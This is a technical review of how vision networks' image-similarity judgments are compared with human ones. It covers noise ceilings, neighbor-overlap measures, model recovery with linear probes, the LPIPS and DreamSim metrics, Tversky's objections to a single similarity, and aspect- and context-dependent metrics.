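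Published ceilings for THINGS differ partly for this reason and partly because they come from different samples. Muttenthaler and colleagues give 67.22%, based on 25 answers to each of 1,000 triplets from the early release. Avitan and Golan get 67.8% with their leave-one-out method and about 30 answers per triplet. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* uses 66.67%. The first figure has a margin of 1.04 points either way, which covers the other two, so all three are compatible with one underlying ceiling. Given that margin, a half-point gap between a network and the ceiling is weak evidence of a real difference.

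The usable range on THINGS therefore runs from 33.3% to about 67%, and some researchers rescale scores to fit it. *Similarity-based representation factorization for revealing interpretable dimensions in representational data* (2026) reports a model with an accuracy of 63.97% where the ceiling was 67.67%. Dividing one by the other gives 94.5%, but that credits the model with what it would get by guessing. Subtracting chance from both gives

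(63.97 − 33.33) / (67.67 − 33.33) = 89.23%

Some scores compare the network with the majority answer instead of individual answers. In the 60-30-10 example, a network that always names the first item scores 100% this way, even though it matches only 60% of individual answers and two people agree only 46% of the time. This explains how networks trained on human-like judgments could score higher than the agreement among people in the Levels dataset. On triplets from broadly different categories, the networks matched the majority in 65.7% to 68.6% of cases, while agreement among people was 61.9%. The networks had learned the typical answer well, but that doesn't mean they judge similarity better than people do.

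### Agreeing about categories but not about neighbors

In the table of birds and trucks, the network has an odd-one-out accuracy of 75% and a rank correlation of 0.77. Yet it has a different nearest neighbor from people for every bird:

| Item | Nearest for people | Nearest for the network |
|---|---|---|
| Duck | Goose | Swan |
| Goose | Swan | Duck |
| Swan | Goose | Duck |
| Truck | Duck | Duck |

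For any of the birds, an explanation that shows its nearest neighbor would show a different bird from the one people find most similar. Both scores are high because most of the triplets and pairs include the truck, and those are easy to get right.

In larger datasets, hard comparisons make up an even smaller share of the triplets. If a collection has ten equally common classes and researchers draw triplets at random, the second and third items each have a one in ten chance of sharing the first item's class, so only 1% of triplets fall within one class. If everyone gives the same answers, a network that guesses on those triplets but matches people on all the others still scores 99.3%, because a third of its guesses are right. With 1,000 equally common classes, only one triplet in a million would fall within one class.

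THINGS contains no such triplets because it has only one photograph per concept, although neighbor explanations often depend on them. Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues (2023) point out in *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* that people's choices among these random objects mainly reflect broad categories, not fine details. Zheng and colleagues had already suggested collecting more triplets within categories when they introduced SPoSE.

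Fitting a linear probe to human similarity judgments can change most of an embedding's nearest neighbors. Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues took CLIP embeddings of the 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set and compared each photograph's nearest neighbor before and after applying a linear probe fitted to THINGS. With an ordinary probe, the nearest neighbor stayed the same for only 12.2% of the photographs. Penalizing departures from the original embedding, as Avitan and Golan later did, raised this to 73.7%. With gLocal, the method from Muttenthaler's team that adds a term penalizing changes in which images lie close together, it was 76.3%.

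Yet gLocal agreed with human similarity judgments almost as well as the ordinary probe did. Two embeddings can therefore have nearly the same human-alignment score but give most images different neighbors. The experiment doesn't show which neighbors people would prefer. People may find some of the new neighbors more similar than the old ones, but the probe got no direct information about this from the THINGS answers.

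Scoring coarse and fine similarity separately shows how agreement differs between them. In the Levels dataset, agreement among people is 61.9% for triplets from broadly different categories, 65.9% for triplets within a category, and 89.2% for triplets that test the boundaries between categories, so each set needs its own ceiling. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) compared coarse and fine agreement with several measures of how well people can interpret vision models. Coarse agreement correlated strongly with interpretability, while the correlations for fine agreement ranged from −0.47 to 0.26 and none was statistically significant. Fine agreement may still be related to interpretability, but these results are a reason not to substitute a coarse score for a fine one.

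### Measuring neighbor agreement directly

Neighbor overlap tests whether two embeddings, or an embedding and a table of human judgments, pick out the same nearby items. For each of n items, take the k nearest items under A and the k nearest under B, count how many appear in both sets, and average:

overlap = (1/(nk)) Σᵢ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)|

With k = 1, people and the network in the bird example share a nearest neighbor only for the truck, so the overlap is 1/4. Gröger and colleagues show that unrelated embeddings have an expected overlap of k/(n − 1), which is 1/3 here. The network's overlap is therefore slightly below chance, even though its rank correlation is 0.77. With only four items, that could easily be an accident.

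Neighbor overlap became popular through *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), which proposes that networks trained on different kinds of data come to represent the world in increasingly similar ways. The paper used it as a less strict definition of agreement after CKA showed only a very weak trend. When Gröger and colleagues later corrected for chance, most of the growing agreement that measures such as CKA had shown between image and text networks disappeared, but the agreement about neighbors remained significant. The networks agreed about which items were close but not about how close they were, a distinction that *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) builds into its measures. These papers compare networks with each other, but the distinction also applies to explanations. If a program shows a neighbor labeled "94% similar", people may agree with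 the choice of neighbor but not with the number.

Overlap scores depend on k, the number of neighbors compared, and on the size of the collection. If k covers the entire collection, the overlap is 1 for any two embeddings. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) shows the effect of collection size. The original study compared the ten nearest neighbors among 1,024 items and found that better language models agreed more with image networks. That trend weakened in larger collections. A larger collection contains more near-duplicates and other close matches, so two embeddings have to agree on finer details to produce the same ten neighbors. A developer who tests a system on 1,000 images and then uses it to search a million can expect a lower overlap.

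*Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes a variant of the overlap score called Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of shared neighbors by the number of distinct items in the two sets combined. If two sets of ten share five items, the overlap is 0.5 but the Jaccard similarity is 5/15 = 0.33. Another variant gives more weight to the shared neighbors that rank closest, which suits explanations that show only one or two examples. *Hierarchical nucleation in deep neural networks* (2020) uses class labels instead, measuring the average share of an item's neighbors that belong to its own class. A developer can use this to estimate how often the neighbors will support the correct label, but not whether people will see a resemblance.

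Agreement about neighbors can also be one-sided. Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, build on a measure called Information Imbalance. It takes each item's nearest neighbor in A and looks up that neighbor's rank r in B, where 1 is the closest item to i and N − 1 the farthest:

Δ(A → B) = [2 / (N(N − 1))] Σ r

In a large collection, a value near 0 means that nearest neighbors in A are also close in B, and near 1 means they are no closer in B than random items. Swapping A and B can give a different result. For a neighbor explanation, A should be the network and B the human judgments, because the program shows the network's neighbors and a person decides whether they are similar. The measure also works when the relationship between the two spaces is curved, because it uses only ranks. Umar and Laio consider CKA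 unsuitable for such cases because it measures matches that a linear transformation can express.

All these measures require knowing which items people find closest, but real training sets contain far too many pairs for people to judge. Checking only the neighbors that a program would show takes far fewer judgments. In a 2AFC task, for example, people could see a test image, its nearest neighbor and another training image from the same class, and say which of the two training images is closer to the test image. The share of choices that favor the neighbor would directly measure how well the program's nearest neighbors match human judgments.

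### Does the best score identify the right network?

Cognitive scientists often rank networks by their accuracy after a linear probe and treat the most accurate one as the best model of human perception. Avitan and Golan tested this reasoning by replacing the human participants with networks, so they knew where the answers came from.

They started with 20 vision networks that differed in design and training, and fitted a full linear probe for each to 4.5 million THINGS answers. They adjusted each network's temperature so that its simulated answers were as inconsistent as human ones, with a noise ceiling of 67.8%. They then picked one network as the source and drew answers to new triplets from its predicted probabilities. After discarding the fitted probes, they fitted a new probe for each of the 20 original networks to the simulated answers and tested it on images not used in the fitting.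 If the ranking is reliable, the source should come first. They repeated this 30 times with each network as the source, for a total of 600 simulations per dataset size.

With a few thousand triplets, the source network came first less than 20% of the time, compared with 5% for a random pick. With 100,000 triplets, the size of a typical small experiment, it came first in less than half of the simulations. The rate leveled off below 80%, even with 4.2 million triplets. When Avitan and Golan added ten more networks, it leveled off near 70%. Identifying the source's type of training was not much easier. The top-ranked network shared that type in only 73.7% of cases, although there were just three types.

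The errors were systematic. One version of CLIP often ranked first on data that other networks had generated, and four of the 20 networks had an average rank worse than second on their own data. Reducing every embedding to 500 numbers, which made every probe the same size, did not improve recovery, so differences in the number of weights did not cause the errors.

A statistical analysis linked the errors to two properties, one of which was how much the probe had changed a network's distances. A network whose distances had to change a lot to match human answers was harder to recover, because other networks could often predict its simulated answers better than it could. Fitting the probes to the same human answers also made the networks more alike, and so harder to tell apart. Before fitting, correlations between different networks' tables of distances were typically between 0.2 and 0.5, and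 afterwards they were much higher.

The second property was effective dimensionality, the number of directions in which the fitted embeddings vary substantially. It equals (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ², where λᵢ is the variance along direction i. Four directions with equal variance give 4, but if one of them has nearly all the variance, the result is close to 1. Sources with a higher effective dimensionality after fitting were harder to recover. Both findings come from a regression across simulations, so they are better evidence of which networks are hard to recover than of why.

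A less flexible probe makes the networks easier to identify, but it predicts human answers less well. The accuracies that Avitan and Golan report for the real THINGS answers show part of this trade-off:

| What W may do | Average accuracy of the 20 networks | Gap between best and worst |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (zero-shot) | 43.2% | 16.8 points |
| Rescale each number | 49.4% | 15.9 points |
| Mix all the numbers | 55.5% | 8.9 points |

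The full probe adds 12 points to the average and cuts the gap between the best and worst networks by almost half. It is the obvious choice for a program that only has to predict which images people will find similar, since such a program doesn't need to resemble human perception internally. But that accuracy is weak evidence that the network had organized images as people do before the probe rearranged them.

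Comparisons between networks, without any human data, show the same pattern. *Measuring the Measures* (2025) tested how well different scores separate families of networks, using d′, the gap between within-family and between-family scores relative to their spread. RSA, which fits no parameters, reached a d′ of about 3.95, compared with 2.02 for a flexible linear mapping.

Better-chosen test items may ease the trade-off. Random triplets are often so easy that every network gives the same answer, and such triplets cannot distinguish between the networks. Avitan and Golan recommend selecting items that the networks answer differently. *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026) did this for pictures of faces. In its simulations, the selected pictures identified the network that produced the simulated judgments more often than random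 pictures did, for all three types of face image.

The 80% limit applies to this set of networks and to the odd-one-out task, and Avitan and Golan expect larger sets to do worse. Their test was also easier than a real comparison with human judgments, because the true source was always among the candidates, whereas none of the 20 networks is a copy of the human mind.

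## How do LPIPS and DreamSim learn from human choices?

A perceptual metric takes two images and returns a distance that should match how different they look to people. Comparing pixels does this badly because a change that is obvious to a viewer, such as blurring a photograph, may alter most pixels only slightly. LPIPS and DreamSim instead compare features from inside neural networks, and adjust the networks to fit people's 2AFC choices. LPIPS learned from choices between distorted patches of photographs, and DreamSim learned from choices between whole images from the same category.

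### LPIPS

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (Zhang, Isola and colleagues, 2018) introduced LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), which uses an existing network, such as the early image classifier AlexNet. Each layer divides the image into a grid and computes a list of numbers, called activations, at every position. Each place in the list is a channel, and its activation is high where a certain visual pattern appears.

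To compare two patches, a program runs both through the network and scales the list at each position to length 1. It then subtracts the two lists at each position, multiplies the difference in each channel by a weight, squares the results and adds them. Finally, it averages over the positions in a layer and sums over the layers:

d(x, x₀) = Σₗ (1/Nₗ) Σₚ ‖wₗ ⊙ (aₗₚ − bₗₚ)‖²

Here aₗₚ and bₗₚ are the scaled lists for the two patches at position p of layer l, Nₗ is the number of positions in that layer, and ⊙ means multiplying channel by channel.

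Suppose a layer has two channels, and at one position the activations are (3, 4) for one patch and (4, 3) for the other. Scaling each to unit length gives (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), which differ by 0.2 in each channel. With both weights at 1, the squared differences add up to 0.08, twice the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine, here 0.04). Lowering the second weight to 0.5 halves that channel's difference before squaring, so the sum falls to 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05.

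The LPIPS weights come from the Berkeley-Adobe Perceptual Patch Similarity (BAPPS) dataset. Workers on Mechanical Turk saw a 64-by-64-pixel image patch and two altered versions of it, and chose the version closer to the original. Zhang and colleagues collected about 484,000 of these judgments. About 350,000 concern patches that the researchers altered on purpose, using ordinary distortions such as noise, blur and compression, or small neural networks that leave typical artifacts. The rest concern the output of real software that enlarges pictures, sharpens video, creates in-between frames or colors black-and-white photographs. The researchers kept the patches small so that people would judge details such as texture rather than what the picture shows.

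In a 2AFC task, people can still choose which aspect of the images to compare. As a check, Zhang and colleagues collected another 28,800 judgments on a question with a correct answer: people saw an original patch and an altered one for a second each and said whether they were the same. Metrics that did well on one task also tended to do well on the other, with a correlation of 0.93.

For training, two people judged each of 151,400 triplets. A small extra network, G, takes the distances d₀ and d₁ from the original to the two versions and estimates the probability that a person chooses the second. If h is the share of people who did so, training minimizes

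−h log G(d₀, d₁) − (1 − h) log[1 − G(d₀, d₁)]

When the two people disagree, h is 0.5, so the ideal output is also 0.5. The weights cannot be negative, because a negative weight would make two patches count as more alike the more they differed in that channel. The standard version keeps the rest of the network fixed, which leaves 1,152 weights to learn for AlexNet. About half of them end up at zero, including 80% of those in the first layer and 28% of those in the last.

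Five people judged each test triplet, and a metric's score on that triplet is the share of their votes that match its output. If four of the five choose the first version, a metric that rates that version as more similar to the reference scores 80%.

| Metric | Deliberate distortions | Real software |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel differences | 68.9% | 60.3% |
| Network with random weights | 70.6% | 61.1% |
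| AlexNet, no fitting to votes | 76.8% | 65.0% |
| AlexNet, channel weights fitted (LPIPS) | 78.7% | 65.3% |
| AlexNet, whole network fitted | 80.6% | 64.3% |
| Human figure | 82.6% | 69.5% |

Most of the improvement over comparing pixels came from AlexNet's original training as a classifier. On images produced by real software, fitting the channel weights added only 0.3 points. Compared with no fitting, fitting the whole network raised the score on the deliberate distortions but lowered it on real software, apparently because the network had learned how people judge those particular distortions.

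The human figure is the rate at which two people agree, which is p² + (1 − p)² if a share p of people choose one version. It isn't a noise ceiling because, as with THINGS, a metric that always picks the more popular answer can score higher.

The figure also overstates how often people agree. Zhang and colleagues appear to apply the formula directly to the five votes, which counts each person as agreeing with themselves. Five people guessing at random would then score 60% on average instead of 50%. Counting only pairs of different people would lower the 69.5% to about 62%, which would mean that LPIPS, at 65.3%, matches a person's choice slightly more often than another person does.

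### DreamSim

In BAPPS, people compare altered copies of the same patch, and in THINGS, they compare different kinds of objects. Neither dataset covers two pictures of the same kind of thing that differ in pose, viewpoint, color or number of items. In *DreamSim*, Fu, Tamir and colleagues (2023) collected judgments of such pictures and used them to train a new metric.

Fu and colleagues call their dataset NIGHTS (Novel Image Generations with Human-Tested Similarity). They gave the image generator Stable Diffusion prompts of the form "An image of a" followed by a category, such as an animal, a food or a type of place. The same prompt produced all three pictures in a triplet, so they share a subject but vary in other ways. People then chose which of two pictures was more similar to the third. Some trials had an obvious answer because one of the two options was identical to the third picture.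 About 20% of participants got at least one of these trials wrong, and the researchers discarded all of those participants' answers.

Fu and colleagues collected votes on 100,000 triplets in ten rounds, dropping a triplet as soon as anyone disagreed with the earlier votes. The second vote alone eliminated 18,904. At the end, 20,019 triplets remained. Each had at least six unanimous votes, and the average was about seven.

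This filtering raises the score a metric can reach. If 95% of people prefer one picture, seven votes will all agree about 70% of the time. If only 70% prefer it, they will agree about 8% of the time. The surviving triplets are therefore mostly ones with a clear answer, and a perfect metric could score close to 100%. On BAPPS, which keeps split votes, no metric could. DreamSim's score of 96.2% on NIGHTS and LPIPS's 65.3% on real software thus do not show how much better DreamSim is. A fair comparison needs the same triplets:

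| Metric | Accuracy on NIGHTS |
|---|---|
| LPIPS | 70.7% |
| CLIP | 83.1% |
| OpenCLIP | 87.6% |
| DINO | 90.1% |
| The last three combined, no fitting | 90.8% |
| Combined, with a small fitted network on top | 93.4% |
| Combined, with the networks themselves adjusted (DreamSim) | 96.2% |

OpenCLIP is an open-source version of CLIP, and DINO is the predecessor of DINOv2. DreamSim joins the embeddings from CLIP, OpenCLIP and DINO into one long list and uses the cosine distance between these lists. For each training triplet, the loss is

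max(0, 0.05 − (distance to rejected picture − distance to chosen picture))

Suppose the chosen picture is 0.28 from the reference and the rejected one is 0.30 away. The order is right, but the gap is only 0.02, so the loss is 0.03 and training pushes the two distances further apart. If the chosen picture's distance falls to 0.20, the gap is 0.10 and the loss is zero.

The three networks have far too many weights to fit with about 16,000 training triplets. Fu and colleagues used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights fixed and learns small corrections to them. This required training only about 0.67% as many parameters as the networks contain, and it worked better than adjusting all the weights. Most of the gain came from LoRA rather than from combining networks, since OpenCLIP tuned with LoRA reached 95.5% by itself. The full combination scored 0.7 points higher, but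 that difference is smaller than the spread across five of its training runs, which scored from 95.1% to 96.3%.

Fu and colleagues tested what DreamSim responds to by replacing either the main object or the background with random noise. DreamSim's choices changed more when the object was replaced. This suggests that DreamSim is less likely than some other metrics to match pictures by their backgrounds, but it does not show whether people weigh objects and backgrounds the way DreamSim does.

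### Order without distance

Since 2AFC answers give only an order, many sets of distances fit them equally well. Suppose a metric places three training images at distances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 from a query. Squaring the distances to get 0.01, 0.04 and 0.16 leaves every 2AFC answer the same, but the third image is now 16 times as far away as the first instead of four times.

Neither training method fully determines the sizes of the distances. DreamSim's loss penalizes a gap smaller than 0.05 between two distances, but gaps of 0.06 and 0.6 both give a loss of zero. In LPIPS, the network G learns to predict people's votes from each pair of distances, so it could compensate if all the distances were squared.

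The choices also don't establish how distances from different references compare. People compared two images with one reference at a time, and the triplets in BAPPS and NIGHTS do not share images. For example, no one judged whether two ducks were more alike than two trucks. A program that only shows neighbors closer than 0.3 could therefore leave out similar images for one query and include dissimilar ones for another.

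How the votes split does give some information about the size of a difference, because people disagree more when the two options are about equally close. The usual accuracy score ignores much of this. If a metric's choice is reduced to right or wrong, a three-to-two vote counts the same as a unanimous one. Hepburn, Santos-Rodgriguez and Portilla (2024), in *Evaluating Perceptual Distance Models by Fitting Binomial Distributions*, proposed a score that uses the whole vote. They estimate the probability P that a person chooses a given image from the votes on other triplets with similar pairs of distances. If M people vote, the probability that n of them choose the image is

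M! / [n!(M − n)!] · Pⁿ(1 − P)^(M − n)

Suppose P for image A is 0.6 under one metric and 0.9 under another, so both predict that most people will choose A. If five people vote three to two for A, the probability of that result is 0.35 under the first metric and 0.07 under the second. If all five choose A, the probabilities are 0.08 and 0.59. The score is the negative logarithm of the probability of the observed votes, averaged over triplets, so lower is better.

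Hepburn and colleagues used a binomial score to measure how accurately metrics predict the way votes split in BAPPS, with lower scores being better. LPIPS scored 1.490, compared with 1.522 for PIM, a metric that learned from neighboring video frames without any human votes. SSIM, an older metric based on local patterns of pixels, scored 1.867. LPIPS had the advantage of training on votes from the same dataset, but PIM matched slightly more of the test votes (69.7% against 68.9%).

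A good binomial score is not evidence that the distances are proportional to the differences people perceive. Before fitting the model, Hepburn and colleagues convert each distance to its relative position among all the distances in the data. Squaring every distance would not change these positions, so it would not change the score either.

*UniSlider* (Serrano-Lozano, Ceylan and colleagues, 2026) tested perceived size more directly. The researchers wanted to build image-editing sliders whose equal steps produce equal visible changes, which requires distances proportional to perceived change. They edited 15 scenes at four strengths each, for example making a scene look slightly or very wintry. Fifteen people compared pairs of edits with the original and chose the edit that had changed it more, making 538 choices in all. From these choices, the researchers calculated a score for each edit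 using the Bradley–Terry model, which places two edits far apart if people nearly always choose the same one and close together if the votes are nearly even.

DreamSim's distances had a correlation of 0.862 with these scores, compared with 0.808 for CLIP and 0.740 for pixel differences. Serrano-Lozano and colleagues conclude that DreamSim is a good but imperfect proxy for the size of a change. The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks that the distances are proportional to perceived change, because with only four strengths, even badly distorted distances can correlate highly with it. For example, 1, 2, 3 and 4 have a correlation of 0.98 with their squares. The researchers also fitted a separate scale for each scene, so the test cannot show that a distance of 0.3 means the same amount of change in different scenes.

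DreamSim's distance was misleading in one reported case, where the instruction was to inflate a ball. At an early step, the distance matched the intended amount of change because a white patch on the ball had turned red. The ball was still flat, so a viewer would see no progress on the requested edit.

### Which metric suits neighbor explanations?

LPIPS is best suited to finding altered copies of the same picture, such as a compressed or blurred version, and is a poor choice for finding different pictures that people consider similar. It compares activations at matching positions, so if the duck is on the left in one picture and on the right in another, it largely compares ducks with water. Its accuracy of 70.7% on NIGHTS is low for a task where guessing gives 50%. When Fu and colleagues used it to search photo collections, low-level features such as background color dominated the results,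 so a search using the picture of the duck on the lake might well return another lake.

DreamSim is a better starting point, because NIGHTS includes the within-class comparisons that THINGS lacks. Fu and colleagues also showed people a query image and one image retrieved by each of five metrics, then asked which of the five was most similar to the query. On a collection of drawings, cartoons and other renditions of objects, people chose DreamSim's image 36.8% of the time and OpenCLIP's 28.7%, where chance would be 20%. On ordinary photographs, the top two were DreamSim at 33.6% and DINO at 28.1%. In both tests, people chose another metric's image over DreamSim's about two thirds of the time.

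DreamSim's high accuracy on NIGHTS may not carry over to a large training set. Such a set can contain many images at almost the same distance from a query, and people may disagree about which is closest. Fu and colleagues removed these cases from NIGHTS. DreamSim was also trained on generated images of everyday subjects, which crowd workers judged in about three seconds each, so the results are a poor guide to what a radiologist would find similar in X-rays. Adjusting the networks to NIGHTS lowered their agreement with people on THINGS, so DreamSim may be worse than the original networks at comparing broad categories.

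A single distance also cannot adapt to the aspect of similarity that matters for a prediction. In *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity*, Wang, Nitzan and colleagues (2026) asked people to pick the odd one out by a named aspect, such as color or pose. DreamSim matched only 50.5% of their choices. DreamSim is also easy to manipulate. In *LipSim*, Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues (2023) showed that an image changed too slightly for people to notice can have as large a DreamSim distance from the original as a picture of something else.

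Developers using DreamSim should show neighbors in order of distance, but should not convert the distances into percentages unless they have used people's ratings to establish what those percentages mean. If a separate classifier makes the prediction, even well-chosen DreamSim neighbors may not reflect what that classifier relied on.

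## Is there one human similarity for a network to match?

LPIPS and DreamSim give each pair of images a single distance, regardless of their order or what other images people see. Training such a metric on human judgments makes sense if people also have roughly one similarity for each pair. Psychologists have disputed this assumption since the 1970s, and recent datasets show how much it can reduce a metric's agreement with human judgments.

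### Where a single distance fails

Distance is symmetric, since A is as far from B as B is from A. In *Features of Similarity*, Tversky (1977) tested whether similarity judgments are also symmetric. Two groups of 77 students rated the same 21 pairs of countries on a 20-point scale, with the order within each pair reversed between groups. For example, one group rated how similar Poland is to the Soviet Union, and the other how similar the Soviet Union is to Poland. On average, ratings were higher when the less prominent country came first.

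Tversky explained this with the contrast model, which treats each item as a set of features:

S(a, b) = θ f(A ∩ B) − α f(A − B) − β f(B − A)

Here f measures how prominent a set of features is. A ∩ B contains the features that a and b share, A − B those only a has, and B − A those only b has. People focus on the item that comes first, so its own features count for more (α is greater than β). Suppose the shared features are worth 5, Poland's own features 1 and the Soviet Union's own features 4. With θ = 1, α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, the similarity of Poland to the Soviet Union is 5 − 0.8 − 0.8 = 3.4. The similarity of the Soviet Union to Poland is 5 − 3.2 − 0.2 = 1.6, so no single distance between two points can match both numbers.

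Neighbor explanations also have a direction. "This case resembles that training case" puts the new case first. In a 2AFC task, people judge which training image is more similar to the new one, so the training image comes first. Reversing the order probably changes similarity judgments only slightly. Medin, Goldstone and Gentner (1993), in *Respects for Similarity*, collected ratings in both directions for 17 pairs of words, and the two averages typically differed by about one point out of 20. Some of that difference must be noise, because different people rated each direction. Tversky also accepts that symmetry is a useful approximation in many settings.

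Distances must also obey the triangle inequality, which means that if A is close to B and B is close to C, then A cannot be very far from C. Tversky's counterexample is that Jamaica is similar to Cuba in location, and Cuba was similar to Russia in politics, but Jamaica and Russia are not similar at all. Pictures can raise the same problem. A picture of a duck on a lake resembles one of a rowing boat on the same lake, which in turn resembles one of a rowing boat in a garage. An embedding that places the middle picture very close to the other two must also place those two fairly close to each other.

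Tversky's third objection concerns the alternatives. With a fixed distance, either Sweden or Hungary is closer to Austria, whatever other countries are on the list. Tversky asked students which of three countries was most similar to Austria, and changed only the third option:

| Choice | Third option is Poland | Third option is Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 49% | 14% |
| Hungary | 36% | 60% |
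| Third option | 15% | 26% |

Tversky argues that people group the countries before choosing the one most like Austria. When the choices are Sweden, Poland and Hungary, people group Poland and Hungary, which were both communist at the time, and match Austria with Sweden. When Norway replaces Poland, they group Norway with Sweden and match Austria with Hungary.

A simpler explanation is substitution. Suppose half of people think Austria is most like the Nordic countries, and half think it is most like its eastern neighbors. Adding Norway splits the first group's votes between Sweden and Norway, so Sweden loses votes even though nobody has changed their mind. In the table, Norway's 26% could account for most of the 35 points Sweden lost.

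In *Revisiting Tversky's diagnosticity principle*, Evers and Lakens (2014) ran two preregistered replications to separate these explanations. They found an average shift of 4.75 points, compared with 9 points across Tversky's 20 sets of countries. Once they ruled out substitution, no reliable shift remained. The entry *Features of similarity* in FORRT's catalog of replications lists the remaining shift as 0.41 points and the outcome as mixed.

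This weakens the evidence that the alternatives change how similar two things seem to a person, but it does not support the idea of a single human similarity. Substitution can happen only if people disagree about whether Austria is more like Sweden or Hungary, and a single distance can match only one of those opinions.

### Similar in what respect?

The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued that "A is similar to B" means little until someone says in what respect. Medin and colleagues review evidence that people's similarity judgments do depend on the respect being considered. In one study, people rated a snake and a raccoon as much more similar when they were told to think about pets.

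People may also choose the respect in which to compare items after seeing them. Medin and colleagues had students rate how similar "sunrise" is to "sunset" and to "sunbeam". When each pair appeared separately, sunbeam was rated more similar, by 5.2 to 4.6 on a nine-point scale. When all three words appeared together, sunset was rated more similar, by 6.4 to 5.7. They suggest that people who see only a pair of opposites notice the difference, while a third word draws attention to what the opposites share. Such reversals occurred in only four of the 38 sets of words.

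Another of their experiments suggests that even an item's features can depend on what it is compared with. Students listed similarities and differences between pairs of drawings. One drawing could be seen as having three prongs or four, and its partner clearly had either three or four. Across 17 such ambiguous drawings, an average of about 16 descriptions per drawing matched the partner and about five matched the other interpretation. Most encoders embed each image separately, so they cannot adjust the ambiguous drawing's embedding to suit its partner.

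Medin and colleagues still defend similarity as a useful concept, because it changes in patterns that researchers can study. They add that similarity in many respects supports inferences that similarity in one respect does not. If two animals are alike in most ways, a fact about one is more likely to hold for the other.

An average over contexts can therefore be useful. Suppose people compare pictures by the animal in 70% of situations and by the setting in 30%, and the distance is 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch. On average, the duck on the lawn is 0.3 from the duck on the lake, and the goose on the lake is 0.7 from it. A metric that uses these averages ranks the duck on the lawn as more similar, which agrees with people 70% of the time. If the split were even, both distances would be 0.5 and the metric would not favor either picture.

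For comparisons between different kinds of objects, an average seems to work well. SPoSE, which represents each object with a single list of numbers, came within four points of the noise ceiling on THINGS, so a model that also accounted for context could improve little on it. But neighbor explanations often compare images of the same kind of object, which may differ in pose, color and background at once.

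### Naming the aspect

Wang and colleagues built a dataset of such images and asked people about each aspect separately. A language model wrote variations of a description, and image generators turned them into 24,342 triplets. Other models proposed aspects in which the three images differed, such as lighting, texture or the pose of an object. For each aspect, five people picked the odd one out or answered "can't tell", and the researchers dropped the aspect if three or more couldn't tell. This gave about 1.04 million votes on 257,391 combinations of triplet and aspect, or between ten and eleven aspects per triplet. One of the aspects is overall similarity.

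A metric with a single distance per pair gives the same odd one out for every aspect. If people choose the first image by color, the second by pose and the third by background, it can be right about only one of the three. The scores show how costly this is:

| Method | Agreement with people's choices |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 33.3% |
| LPIPS | 46.2% |
| DreamSim | 50.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, given the aspect | 58.4% |
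| TPIPS, given the aspect | 64.7% |
| Human consensus | 67.5% |

Wang and colleagues trained a metric called TPIPS (Text-Prompted Image Perceptual Similarity) on these votes, starting from Qwen3-VL-Embedding, which embeds images and text. The version best suited to searching takes an image and the name of an aspect and returns an embedding for that combination, so the duck on the lake has one embedding for "pose" and another for "background". The similarity of two images in an aspect is the cosine between their embeddings for that aspect. Training fits these cosines to the votes with the softmax choice model.

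Another version processes both images and the aspect together, so it can compare the images' parts directly. It agrees with people slightly more often, but a program would have to run it again for every training image compared with a query. The version with separate embeddings can compute its embeddings in advance, although it needs a new set for each aspect. Wang and colleagues built the joint version to be symmetric too, so naming the aspect does not address Tversky's first objection.

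TPIPS is 2.8 points below human consensus, which is the chance that two votes drawn at random from the same set agree. Like the human figure for LPIPS, consensus is not a noise ceiling, and it overstates how often different people agree. Counting only pairs of different people would lower consensus from 67.5% to about 59%. TPIPS would then be ahead of a typical person, but DreamSim would still be well behind.

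The gap was wider on unfamiliar material. Wang and colleagues also collected 2AFC choices between the outputs of 17 image-editing and 3D programs that were not used for the training data. On these choices, TPIPS was 10.0 points below consensus and the best existing model was 15.8 points below.

TPIPS also fails to separate the aspects completely. In one example, the reference shows a pair of ducks and the aspect is the number of objects. Any picture of two things should match equally well, but TPIPS gives other pairs of ducks higher scores than pairs of other objects, though it gives a much lower score to a picture with a different number of ducks. A program that uses TPIPS to show neighbors "similar in number" might therefore choose them partly by animal. Models proposed the aspects, so the dataset may also lack some that matter to people.

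### Letting the query set the context

A program is not always given the aspect that matters. Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, tried to infer it from another image. They used existing data in which people saw a query image surrounded by eight others and picked the two most similar to it. They turned each answer into six triplets, each containing the two chosen images and one of the six unchosen ones. A model must identify the unchosen image as the odd one out, with the query as context.

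The method first applies a correction to every embedding, like the linear probes described earlier, and scales the result to length 1. A small network then turns the query's embedding into a table of weights, A_c, and the similarity of images i and j in the context of query c is

s(i, j | c) = xᵢᵀ A_c xⱼ

If A_c leaves every number unchanged, this is the ordinary cosine. Otherwise some directions in the embedding count for more than others. In one example, the triplet shows a dog, a canoe and a horse pulling a cart, and the query is a deer. Suppose each embedding has one number for animals and one for vehicles, with the dog at (1, 0), the canoe at (0, 1) and the horse and cart at (0.6, 0.8). The horse and cart has a cosine of 0.8 with the canoe and 0.6 with the dog, so the dog is the odd one out. If A_c for the deer doubles the weight of the animal number and halves that of the vehicle number,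 the similarity falls to 0.4 with the canoe and rises to 1.2 with the dog. The canoe is now the odd one out, as the person chose.

The table shows the share of correct answers for DINOv2 and for a version that other researchers had already trained to match human similarity judgments:

| Encoder | Unchanged | Correction only | Correction and context |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, original | 53.6% | 59.0% | 65.7% |
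| DINOv2, human-aligned | 57.7% | 59.8% | 68.7% |

When both encoders are corrected for context, the human-aligned one is only 0.8 points more accurate than the original. Adding the query, which people were comparing the images with, raises the human-aligned encoder's accuracy by 8.9 points. The original encoder with this context also does better than the human-aligned encoder without it, so on this task the context improved accuracy more than earlier training on human similarity did.

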